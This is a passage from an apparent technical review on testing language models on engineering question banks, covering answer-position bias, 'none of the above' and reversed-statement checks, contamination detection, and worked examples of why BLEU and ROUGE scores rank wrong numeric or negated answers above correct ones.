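| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap for every open model in the table. Li and colleagues also credit larger model size with reducing it, but when the models answered directly, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B. In thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, the two DeepSeek models tested had almost no gap.

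The Chinese results matter because many engineering question banks are in Chinese. The sample is smaller, at 1,425 questions, so gaps of two or three points may mean little, but the gaps for the two smallest models are too large to be chance. GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap differs so much from its English result that someone should check its replies for formatting faults before attributing the gap to a preference for a position.

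Worked examples in the prompt can widen the gap. With five examples and direct answers, it rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The right answers in such examples may be unevenly spread over the letters, and a small model can copy the pattern.

Average accuracy can stay steady even when the results on many individual questions change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found no systematic effect on any model's accuracy. The leading models switched between right and wrong on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. Small models switched on 25% to 30%, but their gains and losses cancelled out.

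The new order may not have caused those changes, because a small model might also change many answers if it saw the same questions again in the same order. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, compared reordering with simple repetition on one small set of questions. Grok 4's score changed more when the options were reordered than when the test was repeated in the same order. Across the whole collection, smaller models were more sensitive to order, but leading models were also affected.

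Letter preferences distort scores most when the answer key is uneven too. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing choice questions rarely make D the right answer. Llama models often favoured A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often favoured B. Suppose B is right for 40% of the questions in a model-written bank, and a model picks B whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 70% of the answers, guessing adds 12 percentage points to its score, compared with 7.5 if the right answers were spread evenly across four letters.

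Shuffling the options once at random removes most of this advantage. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used a teachers' test in which the correct answers were already spread about evenly across the options. Some models avoided D, but their ordinary scores were very close to their average over four runs, one for each position of the correct answer.

### Adding "none of the above"

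A model that can answer a question should also be able to reject the remaining options when the correct one is removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in MMLU questions with "None of the above". It covered 28 models, 19 of them open, and reports that performance dropped by 30% to 50%. The score of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores stayed much closer to the original results when the phrase replaced a wrong option.

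The drop was smallest in mathematics, at under 20% for college-level questions. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model works out a mathematical answer before looking for it among the options, so it can detect when none of them matches. In other subjects it may compare the options and pick the most plausible one. If so, accuracy on an engineering bank should fall less for calculation questions than for questions about standards or procedures.

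The result needs some caution because removing the right option can make another one defensible, as when a question about a fetus still offers "an embryo". Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out such questions, but it agreed with human checkers on only 72.4% of a sample, so some unsuitable ones probably remained. People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. In one classroom study that the paper cites, average scores fell from 61% to 42% on such questions.

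Some of the weakness seems to come from choosing "none of the above" too rarely. After further training on questions with this option, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where the option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. The training apparently made the model choose the option more often without making it much better at telling when the option was right.

### Reversing a judgement statement

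A model may tend to give the same answer, "true" or "false", regardless of the statement. The tester can check for this by pairing each statement with its opposite. For example, replacing "lowers" with "raises" in the dew-point statement makes it true instead of false. A model that always answers "true" never gets both statements in a pair right, while random guessing does so 25% of the time.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Another asked "Is this clause valid?", and a third asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means the clause is valid. The table, calculated from Braun's counts, shows how often each model accepted the first option (here, "valid") on the 3,394 English questions.

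| Model | Two options | Plain yes or no | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 63% | 37% | 43% |

A consistent model would have the same figure in every column, but no model comes close. Braun concludes that in English the models are biased towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" means in the question. The middle column fits this conclusion. However, the two-option wording always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option would also have raised the figures in the left column.

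The last column fits the conclusion badly. When "no" meant accepting the first option, all five models accepted it less often than with two options, and the four open models also accepted it less often than with the plain question. A simple bias towards "no" would have made them accept it more often. They may have misinterpreted the double negative. For an engineering bank, it is safer to reverse a statement by changing the key word, such as "raises" to "lowers", than by adding "not" or "disagree".

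*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", including models that reason before answering. Even the grammar of a question can affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that turning true-or-false questions into statements changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.7 points on one set of reasoning problems and by 0.7 points on a set of mathematics problems.

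### Checking whether the model has seen the questions

Changing the question can also help to detect contamination. Balepur and colleagues removed everything that could distinguish the options. One version repeated the right answer in all four options, another left the options blank, and a third omitted them. The model still had to give the letter from the original key, which it could do reliably only if it had memorised that letter. The four open models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

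This test detects only memorization of the exact question and the letter of its answer. It would miss a model that had memorized the right answer but not its letter, or one whose training data contained a reworded copy of the question.

Changing the numbers is a better check for calculation questions. In the hydrograph question from the first section, halving the basin's area while keeping the flows the same doubles the answer from 85 mm to 170 mm. The new options should include both figures, because a model that does the calculation will choose 170 mm, while one that has memorized the published question may choose 85 mm.

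For factual questions, the tester can reword the question and shuffle the options without changing the fact being tested. A drop in the score may indicate contamination, but it may also mean that the new wording is harder. To distinguish the two, the tester should make the same kind of change to some of the firm's own unpublished questions. If accuracy falls by 12 points on the published questions and by 2 on the unpublished ones, the models have probably seen the published ones. If accuracy falls by 12 on both, the changes to the questions are the more likely cause.

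### Choosing checks for an engineering bank

Choice questions are still useful because a script can mark them without a grader model, which avoids grader error and lets another firm repeat the test exactly. Chandak and colleagues accept that choice questions reliably measure performance on a choice test. They also suggest reporting choice scores next to answer matching, because a grader model might wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. Answer matching is also unsuitable for questions with several different right answers, unless the bank lists them all.

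Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider. The main expense for a firm is the experts' time, since more than half of an existing bank might need rewriting before anyone could use it without options.

Better options can remove some of the shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues advise writing right and wrong options by the same method. Without the questions, their models did best on HellaSwag, the only benchmark tested that paired human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones. But careful editing does not always remove the shortcuts. Other researchers made a version of HellaSwag with fewer faults, and the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

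A firm can run the cheapest checks on its whole bank and keep the others for a sample:

| Change | Work for the firm's experts | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | None | The model prefers certain letters, or its answers are unstable |
| Show only the options | None | The options give away the answer |
| Replace the right option with "none of the above" | Check that no other option has become defensible | The model picks the nearest option |
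| Reverse the statements | Write and check the opposites | The model favours one verdict |
| Change the numbers | Recalculate the answers | The model remembers the published question |
| Remove the options | Rewrite the questions and mark the answers | The model depends on the options |

For a bank of 300 four-option questions, testing the right answer in each position takes 1,200 replies, which an open model can produce on the firm's own machines without a fee. The tester should count how many questions the model gets right in all four positions, as well as its average accuracy. If two models each have 70% accuracy in every position, but one gets 65% of the questions right in all four positions and the other only 40%, the first is much safer to use.

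If the score drops only when the options are removed, the firm knows that the model can recognise the right answer to these questions without help from the letters, the wording or a remembered key, but not yet whether it can produce that answer unaided. A sample of 100 questions is enough to detect a drop as large as EPRI's. If the model answers 30 questions correctly only with the options and 5 only without them, McNemar's test gives 25² / 35, or about 17.9, far above the threshold of 3.84.

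## How BLEU and ROUGE are calculated, and why they miss engineering errors

A tester has to score written answers to find out whether a model can produce a correct answer unaided. BLEU and ROUGE make this scoring easy, but neither checks whether an answer is true.

### What the two scores were made for

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in the early 2000s to test machine translation. They designed it to score a whole set of translated sentences against several human translations of each. Over a whole set, an unusual but correct word in one sentence has little effect on the score, and the several human translations cover some of the acceptable wordings.

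Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) in 2004 to test summaries written by computer programs. It measures how much of a human summary also appears in the program's summary.

A translation or summarising program works from a source text. If the source gives a pressure of 1.5 MPa, the program only has to copy the figure. A model answering an engineer's question usually has to supply the figure itself, so factual errors are a much bigger risk. Engineering testers also tend to have only one reference answer per question, and they often score each answer separately and average the results.

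### Calculating BLEU

Suppose a question asks about a relief valve, which protects equipment by letting out excess pressure. The eight-word reference answer is "the relief valve must open at 1.5 MPa". A model writes "the relief valve must open at 15 MPa", a pressure ten times too high.

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the answer / all n-grams in the answer

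The software clips the count of matches, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "valve" once, the answer "valve valve valve valve" has a single-word precision of 1/4, rather than the 4/4 it would have without clipping.

Seven of the eight words in the wrong answer about the valve match the reference. Five of its seven two-word sequences match, all except "at 15" and "15 MPa". Four of its six three-word sequences match, as do three of its five four-word sequences.

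BLEU-4 combines these precisions in a geometric mean, which for four numbers is the fourth root of their product. It then multiplies by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the answer and r is the length of the reference. The penalty is needed because an answer consisting only of "the relief valve must" would get full marks on precision alone.

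In the example both texts have eight words, so the penalty is e⁰, or 1. The product 7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. Many papers multiply the score by 100, which gives 71 here.

### Calculating ROUGE

ROUGE-N divides by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the answer:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this series has L words, recall is L divided by the length of the reference, and precision is L divided by the length of the answer. A general formula combines them:

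ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the formula reduces to 2L divided by the combined length of the two texts. A higher β gives recall more weight. The "15 MPa" answer shares seven words with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 14/16, or 0.875.

Another answer, "the relief valve must not open at 1.5 MPa", is wrong and dangerous. The answer "set it to lift at 1500 kPa" is right, because 1500 kPa equals 1.5 MPa and engineers often say that a relief valve "lifts" when it opens.

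| | "15 MPa" (wrong) | "must not open" (wrong) | "1500 kPa" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/8 | 8/9 | 1/7 |
| Two-word runs | 5/7 | 6/8 | 0/6 |
| Three-word runs | 4/6 | 4/7 | 0/5 |
| Four-word runs | 3/5 | 2/6 | 0/4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (β = 1) | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The correct answer scores lowest on both metrics by a wide margin, because the only word it shares with the reference is "at". If the tester reports recall alone, as some do, the "must not open" answer gets a perfect ROUGE-L of 1, because it contains every word of the reference in the same order.

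### Why a wrong number costs so little

BLEU and ROUGE give a number, a unit or the word "not" no more weight than "the", even though any one of them may determine whether an engineering answer is right.

How much a changed word lowers BLEU depends mainly on its position. The word "15" is next to last, so it breaks only two of the five four-word runs, while a change in the middle of the sentence breaks more. If a model writes "the relief valve shall open at 1.5 MPa", using the verb that many standards prefer, four of the five runs fail to match and BLEU-4 drops to 0.50. This answer is correct but scores below both of the wrong ones. Its ROUGE-L is 0.875, the same as for the tenfold error in pressure.

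The same problem occurs in real answers. Lovin (2025), in *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, built a question-answering system for sustainability reporting standards. One test question asked for the category of a fuel-economy metric and how to calculate it. All the models below gave the formula, but only the fine-tuned one named the right category, "Quantitative".

| Model | Category given | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
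|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Quantitative (right) | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | The metric's code number | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The metric's code number | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Fleet Fuel Management | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The right answer scores only 0.05 higher on BLEU than the original Llama 3.1 8B's answer. Mixtral made an error in the same place but scored about 0.3 lower, mostly because it added accurate details about payload and types of transport. The extra length lowered its score far more than the wrong category lowered the Llama models' scores.

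Lovin recognises that BLEU and ROUGE are sensitive to exact phrasing, but considers them suitable for short factual questions about one industry, where a correct answer should score above 0.9 on both. The fuel-economy question was about one industry, but its correct answer scored 0.65 on BLEU and 0.77 on ROUGE. Another question asked how distributors could reduce the environmental impact of their logistics. The model listed all four measures in the reference answer, in almost the same words, and scored 0.34 and 0.57. A longer answer that added two measures not in the standard scored 0.13 and 0.28, and was correctly ranked lower.

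Overlap scores can also lead a firm to choose a different system. Lovin tried several ways of cutting the standards into passages for retrieval:

| Passages | Choice accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 512 tokens | 80.65% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Cut at headings, with tables kept whole | 84.52% | 0.04 | 0.19 |

These figures are for questions about one industry. Based on choice accuracy, a tester would probably split the text at headings, but would reject that method based on BLEU. The lead in accuracy may be chance, because several of Lovin's accuracies are multiples of 1/31 and so probably come from only 31 questions. But the drop in BLEU from 0.41 to 0.04 is too large to ignore, and choice accuracy did not fall with it. The model may have written longer answers when it received whole sections. Someone would have to read the answers to find out whether they were also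 worse.

### Word order, length and the single reference

Contrary to Lovin's description, ROUGE-L depends on word order and does not measure semantic similarity. "At 1.5 MPa the relief valve must open" has the same eight words and the same meaning as the reference, but the longest sequence of words in the same order is only "the relief valve must open". Its ROUGE-L score is therefore 5/8, or 0.625, well below the scores of both wrong answers. Its BLEU-4 score is 0.69, just under the score for 15 MPa.

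Both metrics give lower scores to answers that are much shorter or longer than the reference. An engineer who asks for the opening pressure may need only "1.5 MPa". This answer has a ROUGE-L of 0.4 and a BLEU-4 of 0, since two words contain no three-word or four-word runs. Suppose another model copies the reference sentence exactly and adds 24 words of explanation. All eight words of the reference are already matched, so clipping prevents the extra words from counting as matches. ROUGE-L is again 0.4, and BLEU-4 is 0.21. Adding an explanation therefore lowers a model's score, even if the explanation is sound.

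Scoring against a single reference works worst when a question has several right answers. If the question is what makes a pump cavitate (form damaging vapour bubbles) and the reference is "low suction pressure", the answer "a clogged inlet strainer" scores zero on every measure. A maintenance engineer might find that answer more useful than the reference, because a blocked strainer is a common cause of low suction pressure.

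### Smoothing

The score for "1500 kPa" is zero because BLEU uses a geometric mean, and one precision of zero makes the whole product zero. This rarely happens when BLEU is used as its designers intended, with the matches added up over all the sentences before any precision is calculated. If the three answers about the valve made up the whole test, the pooled precisions would be 16/24, 11/21, 8/18 and 5/15, and BLEU-4 would be 0.48. Scoring each answer separately and taking the mean gives 0.43.

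Testers who score answers one at a time usually apply smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. One of several methods counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth, which raises the right answer's score from 0 to 0.06. Another adds one to the top and bottom of the fractions for runs of two words or more, which raises the score to 0.14. Both scores are still far below those of the wrong answers. The choice of method can matter on a bank of short answers, where zeros are common, and readers cannot compare a paper's BLEU scores with anyone else's unless the paper names its method.

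### Splitting text into words

Before counting n-grams, the software has to split the text into tokens. In English it can split at the spaces, but if a model writes "1.5MPa" without a space, the number and unit become one token, which matches neither "1.5" nor "MPa" in the reference. The answer is also one token shorter, so it incurs a brevity penalty. Its BLEU-4 is 0.70, slightly below the 0.71 for an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

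Removing punctuation can also hide errors. A filter that deletes full stops turns "1.5" into "15", so the wrong answer becomes identical to the reference and scores 1. A filter that deletes hyphens may turn −10 °C into 10 °C.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so the tester must either use software to find the words or count single characters. The sentence 安全阀必须在1.5兆帕时开启 means "the safety valve must open at 1.5 megapascals". It has seven words (安全阀 / 必须 / 在 / 1.5 / 兆帕 / 时 / 开启) or 14 characters, including the digits and decimal point. Again, a model writes 15 instead of 1.5:

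| Unit | BLEU-4, no smoothing | BLEU-4, smoothed by halves | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Characters | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The wrong number is the fourth of seven words, so every four-word run includes it and BLEU-4 is zero. If the score is calculated on characters instead, the error is only a missing decimal point, and most of the four-character runs still match. The same wrong answer can therefore have a BLEU-4 of 0, 0.41 or 0.79, depending on two settings that papers often leave out.

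*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured how much such details affect ROUGE. The study reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores and found that only 20% gave enough information to reproduce the scores, and only 5% listed their ROUGE settings.

Grusky then scored one set of news summaries under ten different settings. Reducing words to their stems, so that "valves" matches "valve", raised ROUGE-L by 1.31 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Treating each summary as one long sentence lowered it by 11.17 points, and reporting recall instead of the balanced score raised it by 9.92. By comparison, the five leading models on that test differed by an average of only 0.53 points. Many papers also used faulty software. Grusky tested 17 unofficial ROUGE packages and found scoring errors in 16 of them.

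Readers should therefore be cautious about a table that compares a new model's ROUGE-L with figures copied from earlier papers, because a lead of two or three points could come entirely from differences in the scoring software.

### What LLaMA Factory computes

Many engineers who fine-tune an open model don't make these choices themselves, because the choices are built into their toolkit. For example, the public code of LLaMA Factory (LlamaFactory, 2024) calculates four overlap scores for each answer: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4. It multiplies the scores by 100 and averages each one over all the answers.

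For ROUGE, the toolkit splits the text with jieba, a program that finds word boundaries in Chinese. For BLEU-4, it splits the text into single characters, even in English, and smooths any zeros by the halving method. Spaces count as characters too. With these settings, BLEU-4 measures how many runs of up to four letters the answers have in common, which makes the scores for the three valve answers much higher:

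| Answer | BLEU-4 by words | BLEU-4 by LLaMA Factory's method |
|---|---|---|
| "15 MPa" (wrong) | 71 | 93 |
| "must not open" (wrong) | 60 | 89 |
| "1500 kPa" (right) | 0 | 14 |

A user, 01WarpDrive (2024), pointed out in *Update src\llamafactory\train\sft\metric.py* that the code appeared to be designed for Chinese and passed English to BLEU as letters, and proposed counting words in both languages and removing punctuation. But a later script from LlamaFactory (2025) still counts characters. This is defensible for Chinese, because it avoids errors in splitting text into words, but character-based scores are not comparable with word-based ones. For instance, the BLEU-4 of 61.61 reported for EcoPowerGPT would be a remarkably close match if it was calculated on words, but less impressive if it was calculated on characters.

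These defaults probably help explain why papers on adapted models report BLEU-4 and ROUGE so often. LLaMA Factory's documentation offers only three ready-made tests for exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese banks C-Eval and CMMLU, and all three are general. An engineer with a private bank of petroleum questions would have to write some code to measure choice accuracy. The overlap scores need only a file of questions and reference answers, which anyone who has fine-tuned a model on such pairs already has.

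The code's history also suggests that researchers use these scores out of habit. A note at the top of the code credits an example script for summarising text and the fine-tuning code for ChatGLM-6B, an early Chinese open model. Scores suited to summaries therefore seem to have passed from one toolkit to the next, and then into engineering papers. This is an inference, and confirming it would require checking which scoring software the papers used.

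The example settings for the overlap test limit it to 50 samples, so an engineer who copies them without changing the limit will test the model on only a small part of a large question bank.

The toolkit also has a measure called accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely next token matches the reference answer when the model is given the reference text up to that point. This is different from the share of questions answered correctly. If every word were one token, a model that predicted "15" instead of "1.5" and got everything else right would score 88%. A firm that sees "accuracy" in a paper on written answers should check which of the two measures it is.

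### Overlap scores on choice answers

Toolkits such as LLaMA Factory accept any pair of texts, so a tester can run BLEU on choice and judgement questions, but the results are hard to interpret at best. A reply of "B" has no runs of two or more characters, so BLEU-4 without smoothing is zero even when B is right. With smoothing by halves, a correct "B" scores (1 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/4), or 0.35. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have a choice accuracy of 100% and a BLEU-4 of 35 out of 100.

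The same method gives even stranger scores on judgement questions in Chinese. If the answer key is 正确 (correct), a reply of 正确 scores 0.59. A reply of 不正确 (incorrect) scores 0.45, about three quarters as much, because two of its three characters match the key.

Comparing the full text of the options doesn't help. In the unit hydrograph question from the first section, the right option was 85 mm and the others were 10, 22.25, 15 and 50 mm. All four wrong options share "mm" with the right one, so each has a ROUGE-L of 0.5.

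For similar reasons, Lovin scored choice questions by accuracy and kept BLEU and ROUGE for written answers. The project used these two scores to compare answers with the passage of the standard that they came from. The right option might be "All of the above", which would score zero because the phrase does not occur in the passage. Well-designed wrong options resemble the right one, so several of them could score highly. A choice question has a key, and checking a reply against it is easier and more informative than measuring text similarity.

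### Adding references, weighting terms and using BERTScore

People who use overlap scores for written answers often suggest repairs to the scores. The three valve answers are useful for testing these repairs.

Adding references helps right answers with unusual wording. Suppose the bank also lists "the valve must lift at 1500 kPa" as a reference answer. The right answer now shares the sequence "lift at 1500 kPa" with a reference, and its BLEU-4 rises from 0 to 0.41. The wrong answers stay at 0.71 and 0.60, so they still score higher.

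A second reference can even raise the BLEU score of a wrong answer, because each n-gram may match any one of the references. The answer "the relief valve must open at 1500 MPa" gives a pressure a thousand times too high, but "1500" can match one reference and "MPa" the other. The answer's BLEU-4 score rises from 0.71 with one reference to 0.77 with two.

Another idea is to give important terms more weight. The bibliography *N-Gram Matching Metrics* lists a proposal from 2004, by Bogdan Babych and Anthony Hartley, to weight n-grams by their frequency. In an engineering version, the tester could count every number and unit five times as much as an ordinary word. The next table applies this to single words, using the balanced average of precision and recall:

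| Weighting | "15 MPa" (wrong) | "must not open" (wrong) | "1500 kPa" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Numbers and units × 5 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Numbers, units and "not" × 5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The weighting correctly lowers the score for 15 MPa. But it also lowers the score for the correct answer, 1500 kPa, because its number and unit both differ from the reference, and it raises the score for the "must not open" answer unless the tester also weights "not". Weighting words by rarity would not solve this, because "not" is one of the most common words in English. A script that converted both pressures to the same unit before comparing them would accept 1500 kPa and reject 15 MPa, but it would still accept the answer that the valve must not open.

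BERTScore is the most promising of these fixes because it does not require identical words. It uses BERT, a language model that represents each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers. As Lovin explains, BERTScore compares these lists by cosine similarity. It pairs each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and averages the similarities.

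BERTScore should raise the right answer's score considerably, since "lift" is close to "open" in a sentence about valves and "kPa" is close to "MPa". But the wrong answers should still score very highly. In "the relief valve must open at 15 MPa", seven words have an identical partner in an almost identical context, and "15" is a number in the same place as "1.5". Adding "not" leaves every word of the reference with an exact partner. The calculation doesn't convert units, so 1500 kPa would gain little or nothing from being equal to 1.5 MPa. BERTScore would probably narrow the gap but still score the wrong answers above the right one.

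BLEURT, a related score, uses a BERT model trained further on human ratings of text. It could learn that "not" matters if the raters penalized such errors heavily and the training examples included enough of them. Lovin notes that both newer scores agree with human judgement better than BLEU and ROUGE do, but a score can agree better on average and still miss errors like these.

A firm can test any scoring software in an afternoon before relying on it. For each of 20 of the firm's own questions, an engineer writes a right answer that is worded differently from the reference answer, and a wrong answer that copies the reference but changes a number, a unit or a "not". If the software often scores the wrong answer higher, the firm should not use its scores to decide which model gives correct answers.

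## Studies comparing BLEU and ROUGE with human judgements of correctness

Invented answers about a relief valve show that BLEU and ROUGE can rank a wrong answer above a right one, but not how often this happens with real answers. To find out, researchers calculate overlap scores for a set of model answers, have people mark the same answers, and measure how well the scores agree with the marks.

Studies usually report the agreement between BLEU or ROUGE scores and human scores as a correlation. It is 1 when the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores come to a straight line on a graph, and Spearman's does the same with their ranks. Kendall's compares answers two at a time, checking whether both scores rank the same one higher. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation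 of 0.3 means the scores agree on 65% of pairs and disagree on 35%.

### Comparing models and judging single answers

Studies can correlate overlap scores with human marks across models, using each model's average score and average mark, or across answers, using the score and mark for each answer. The same metric can correlate strongly with human marks in one case and weakly in the other.

Suppose that right answers average 45 on ROUGE-L and wrong ones 40, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% of the time, little better than chance. Now suppose that one model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 60%. Their expected average scores are 44 and 43. Random variation mostly cancels out over 1,000 answers, so the better model scores higher about 93% of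 the time.

That works only if both models write in the same style. If the better model gives longer explanations and loses 3 points on every answer because of them, its average drops to 41 and it finishes second. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the style penalty applies to all of them.

An engineer at work reads one answer at a time and has no reference answer for calculating its BLEU score, so they have to rely on an earlier test. A good average score in that test is reassuring only if the answers that scored well were mostly right. The correlation between BLEU scores and human judgements of correctness across individual answers measures this. Testers can also use it to judge whether reading the lowest-scoring answers is a quick way to find a model's mistakes.

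### What translation researchers found

Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) report that BLEU correlates reasonably well with human judges in machine translation, but that researchers very often use it on single sentences with one reference translation, which its designers did not intend. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) had already argued, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, that the field relied on BLEU too heavily. They gave two counterexamples to its correlation with human judgement and concluded that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

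The broadest check is *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018), which covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for diagnostic tests of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for work outside translation, judging individual texts, or testing scientific hypotheses. A paper that reports BLEU-4 on written engineering answers as proof that fine-tuning worked is using BLEU both outside translation and to test a hypothesis. The review is older than today's chat models, so evidence about how BLEU behaves on their answers has to come from newer studies.

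### Explanations of engineering rules

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest engineering evidence. Its 1,451 questions are about the 140-page rulebook for Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition, and a real car designed by a team at MIT. In 136 of them, the model receives a drawing or performance data and has to determine whether the design complies with a rule. Of these, 120 concern dimensions and 16 concern functional performance, such as whether a part can withstand the stress on it. The model outputs an explanation and then a yes or no answer.

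The researchers scored the yes-or-no decisions by accuracy and compared the explanations with ones written by people. With only one human explanation per question, BLEU-4 was always near zero, so they used BLEU-2 instead.

In *MCERF*, Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on the same questions. Their system searches images of the rulebook's pages instead of text extracted from them, and one version, Vision2Text, also describes each drawing or chart in words before the model answers. Three of the researchers behind the original benchmark took part, so the work is not fully independent. The table gives results from both studies, with overlap scores on a scale of 0 to 1.

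| System | Dimension decisions right | BLEU-2 / ROUGE-L | Functional decisions right | BLEU-2 / ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole rulebook | 83% | 0.18 / 0.34 | 94% | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.0, simple retrieval | 53% | 0.18 / 0.34 | 44% | 0.27 / 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 68% | 0.11 / 0.26 | 75% | 0.18 / 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, MCERF retrieval | 75% | 0.12 / 0.27 | 75% | 0.14 / 0.31 |
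| GPT-5-mini, MCERF Vision2Text | 82% | 0.11 / 0.27 | 94% | 0.12 / 0.28 |

Gemini's decisions about dimensions were barely better than guessing, yet its explanations scored as well as those of GPT-4o with the whole rulebook. On functional questions it did worse than chance but had the highest overlap scores of all. (The MCERF paper reprints Gemini's functional accuracy as 88%, apparently copied from Claude's figure in the next column.) Doris and colleagues suspect that Gemini's explanations scored well because they were short, close in length to the human ones. Cosine similarity, by contrast, ranked GPT-4o with the whole rulebook above Gemini on both kinds of question.

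A single model that gives terse answers can distort a correlation across models. For the seven systems in the original study, the correlation between functional accuracy and BLEU-2 is 0.04. Leaving out Gemini, the terse model, raises it to 0.76.

The newer results are similar for functional questions. Vision2Text made more correct decisions than GPT-4o with simple retrieval but had lower BLEU and ROUGE scores. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues argue that its explanations were sound but differed from the human ones in structure and vocabulary, and they warn against using BLEU and ROUGE as the main measures. On dimension questions, however, replacing simple retrieval with their own retrieval method raised GPT-4o's accuracy and slightly raised both overlap scores, so their description of the scores as moving in the opposite direction to accuracy is too strong.

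Both studies provide limited evidence about correctness. The functional results come from 16 questions, so the difference between 75% and 94% is three answers and could be due to chance. More importantly, nobody marked the explanations. A model can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, and some explanations with low overlap scores may actually have been poor.

The engineering evidence most favourable to ROUGE comes from the test of retrieval on industrial questions by Liu, Ren and colleagues, described in the section on adapted models. Across the test's five published set-ups, average ROUGE-L has a correlation of 0.99 with the share of answers that experts judged correct. But those set-ups use only two models, and retrieval could raise both figures for different reasons. None of these three engineering studies reports a correlation across individual answers.

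A firm could fill that gap for its own question bank by having an engineer mark 200 answers. The correlation between those marks and ROUGE-L would have a margin of error of about 0.14 if the true value is near zero, which is small enough to distinguish a useless score from a moderately useful one. The firm would also learn what share of the answers were right, which it had wanted the overlap score to estimate.

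### Medical answers marked by experts

Direct evidence exists for medicine but not for engineering. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected 16,041 expert judgements of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese, and compared these judgements with several automatic scores, answer by answer. Most of the answers came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Qwen-VL-Chat.

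The Chinese results are the most relevant because the expert marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for factual consistency with the reference answer. The next table shows the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. The last row is for a grader model that marked the same answers.

| Score | Skin conditions | General medical questions | Wound care |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
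| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| A variant of BLEU | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as grader | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

ROUGE-L, the version that engineering papers usually report, was a very poor predictor of the expert's marks. On skin conditions, its Pearson correlation with them was 0.15, which means that it accounts for about 2% of their variation. On wound care, it had no relationship with them.

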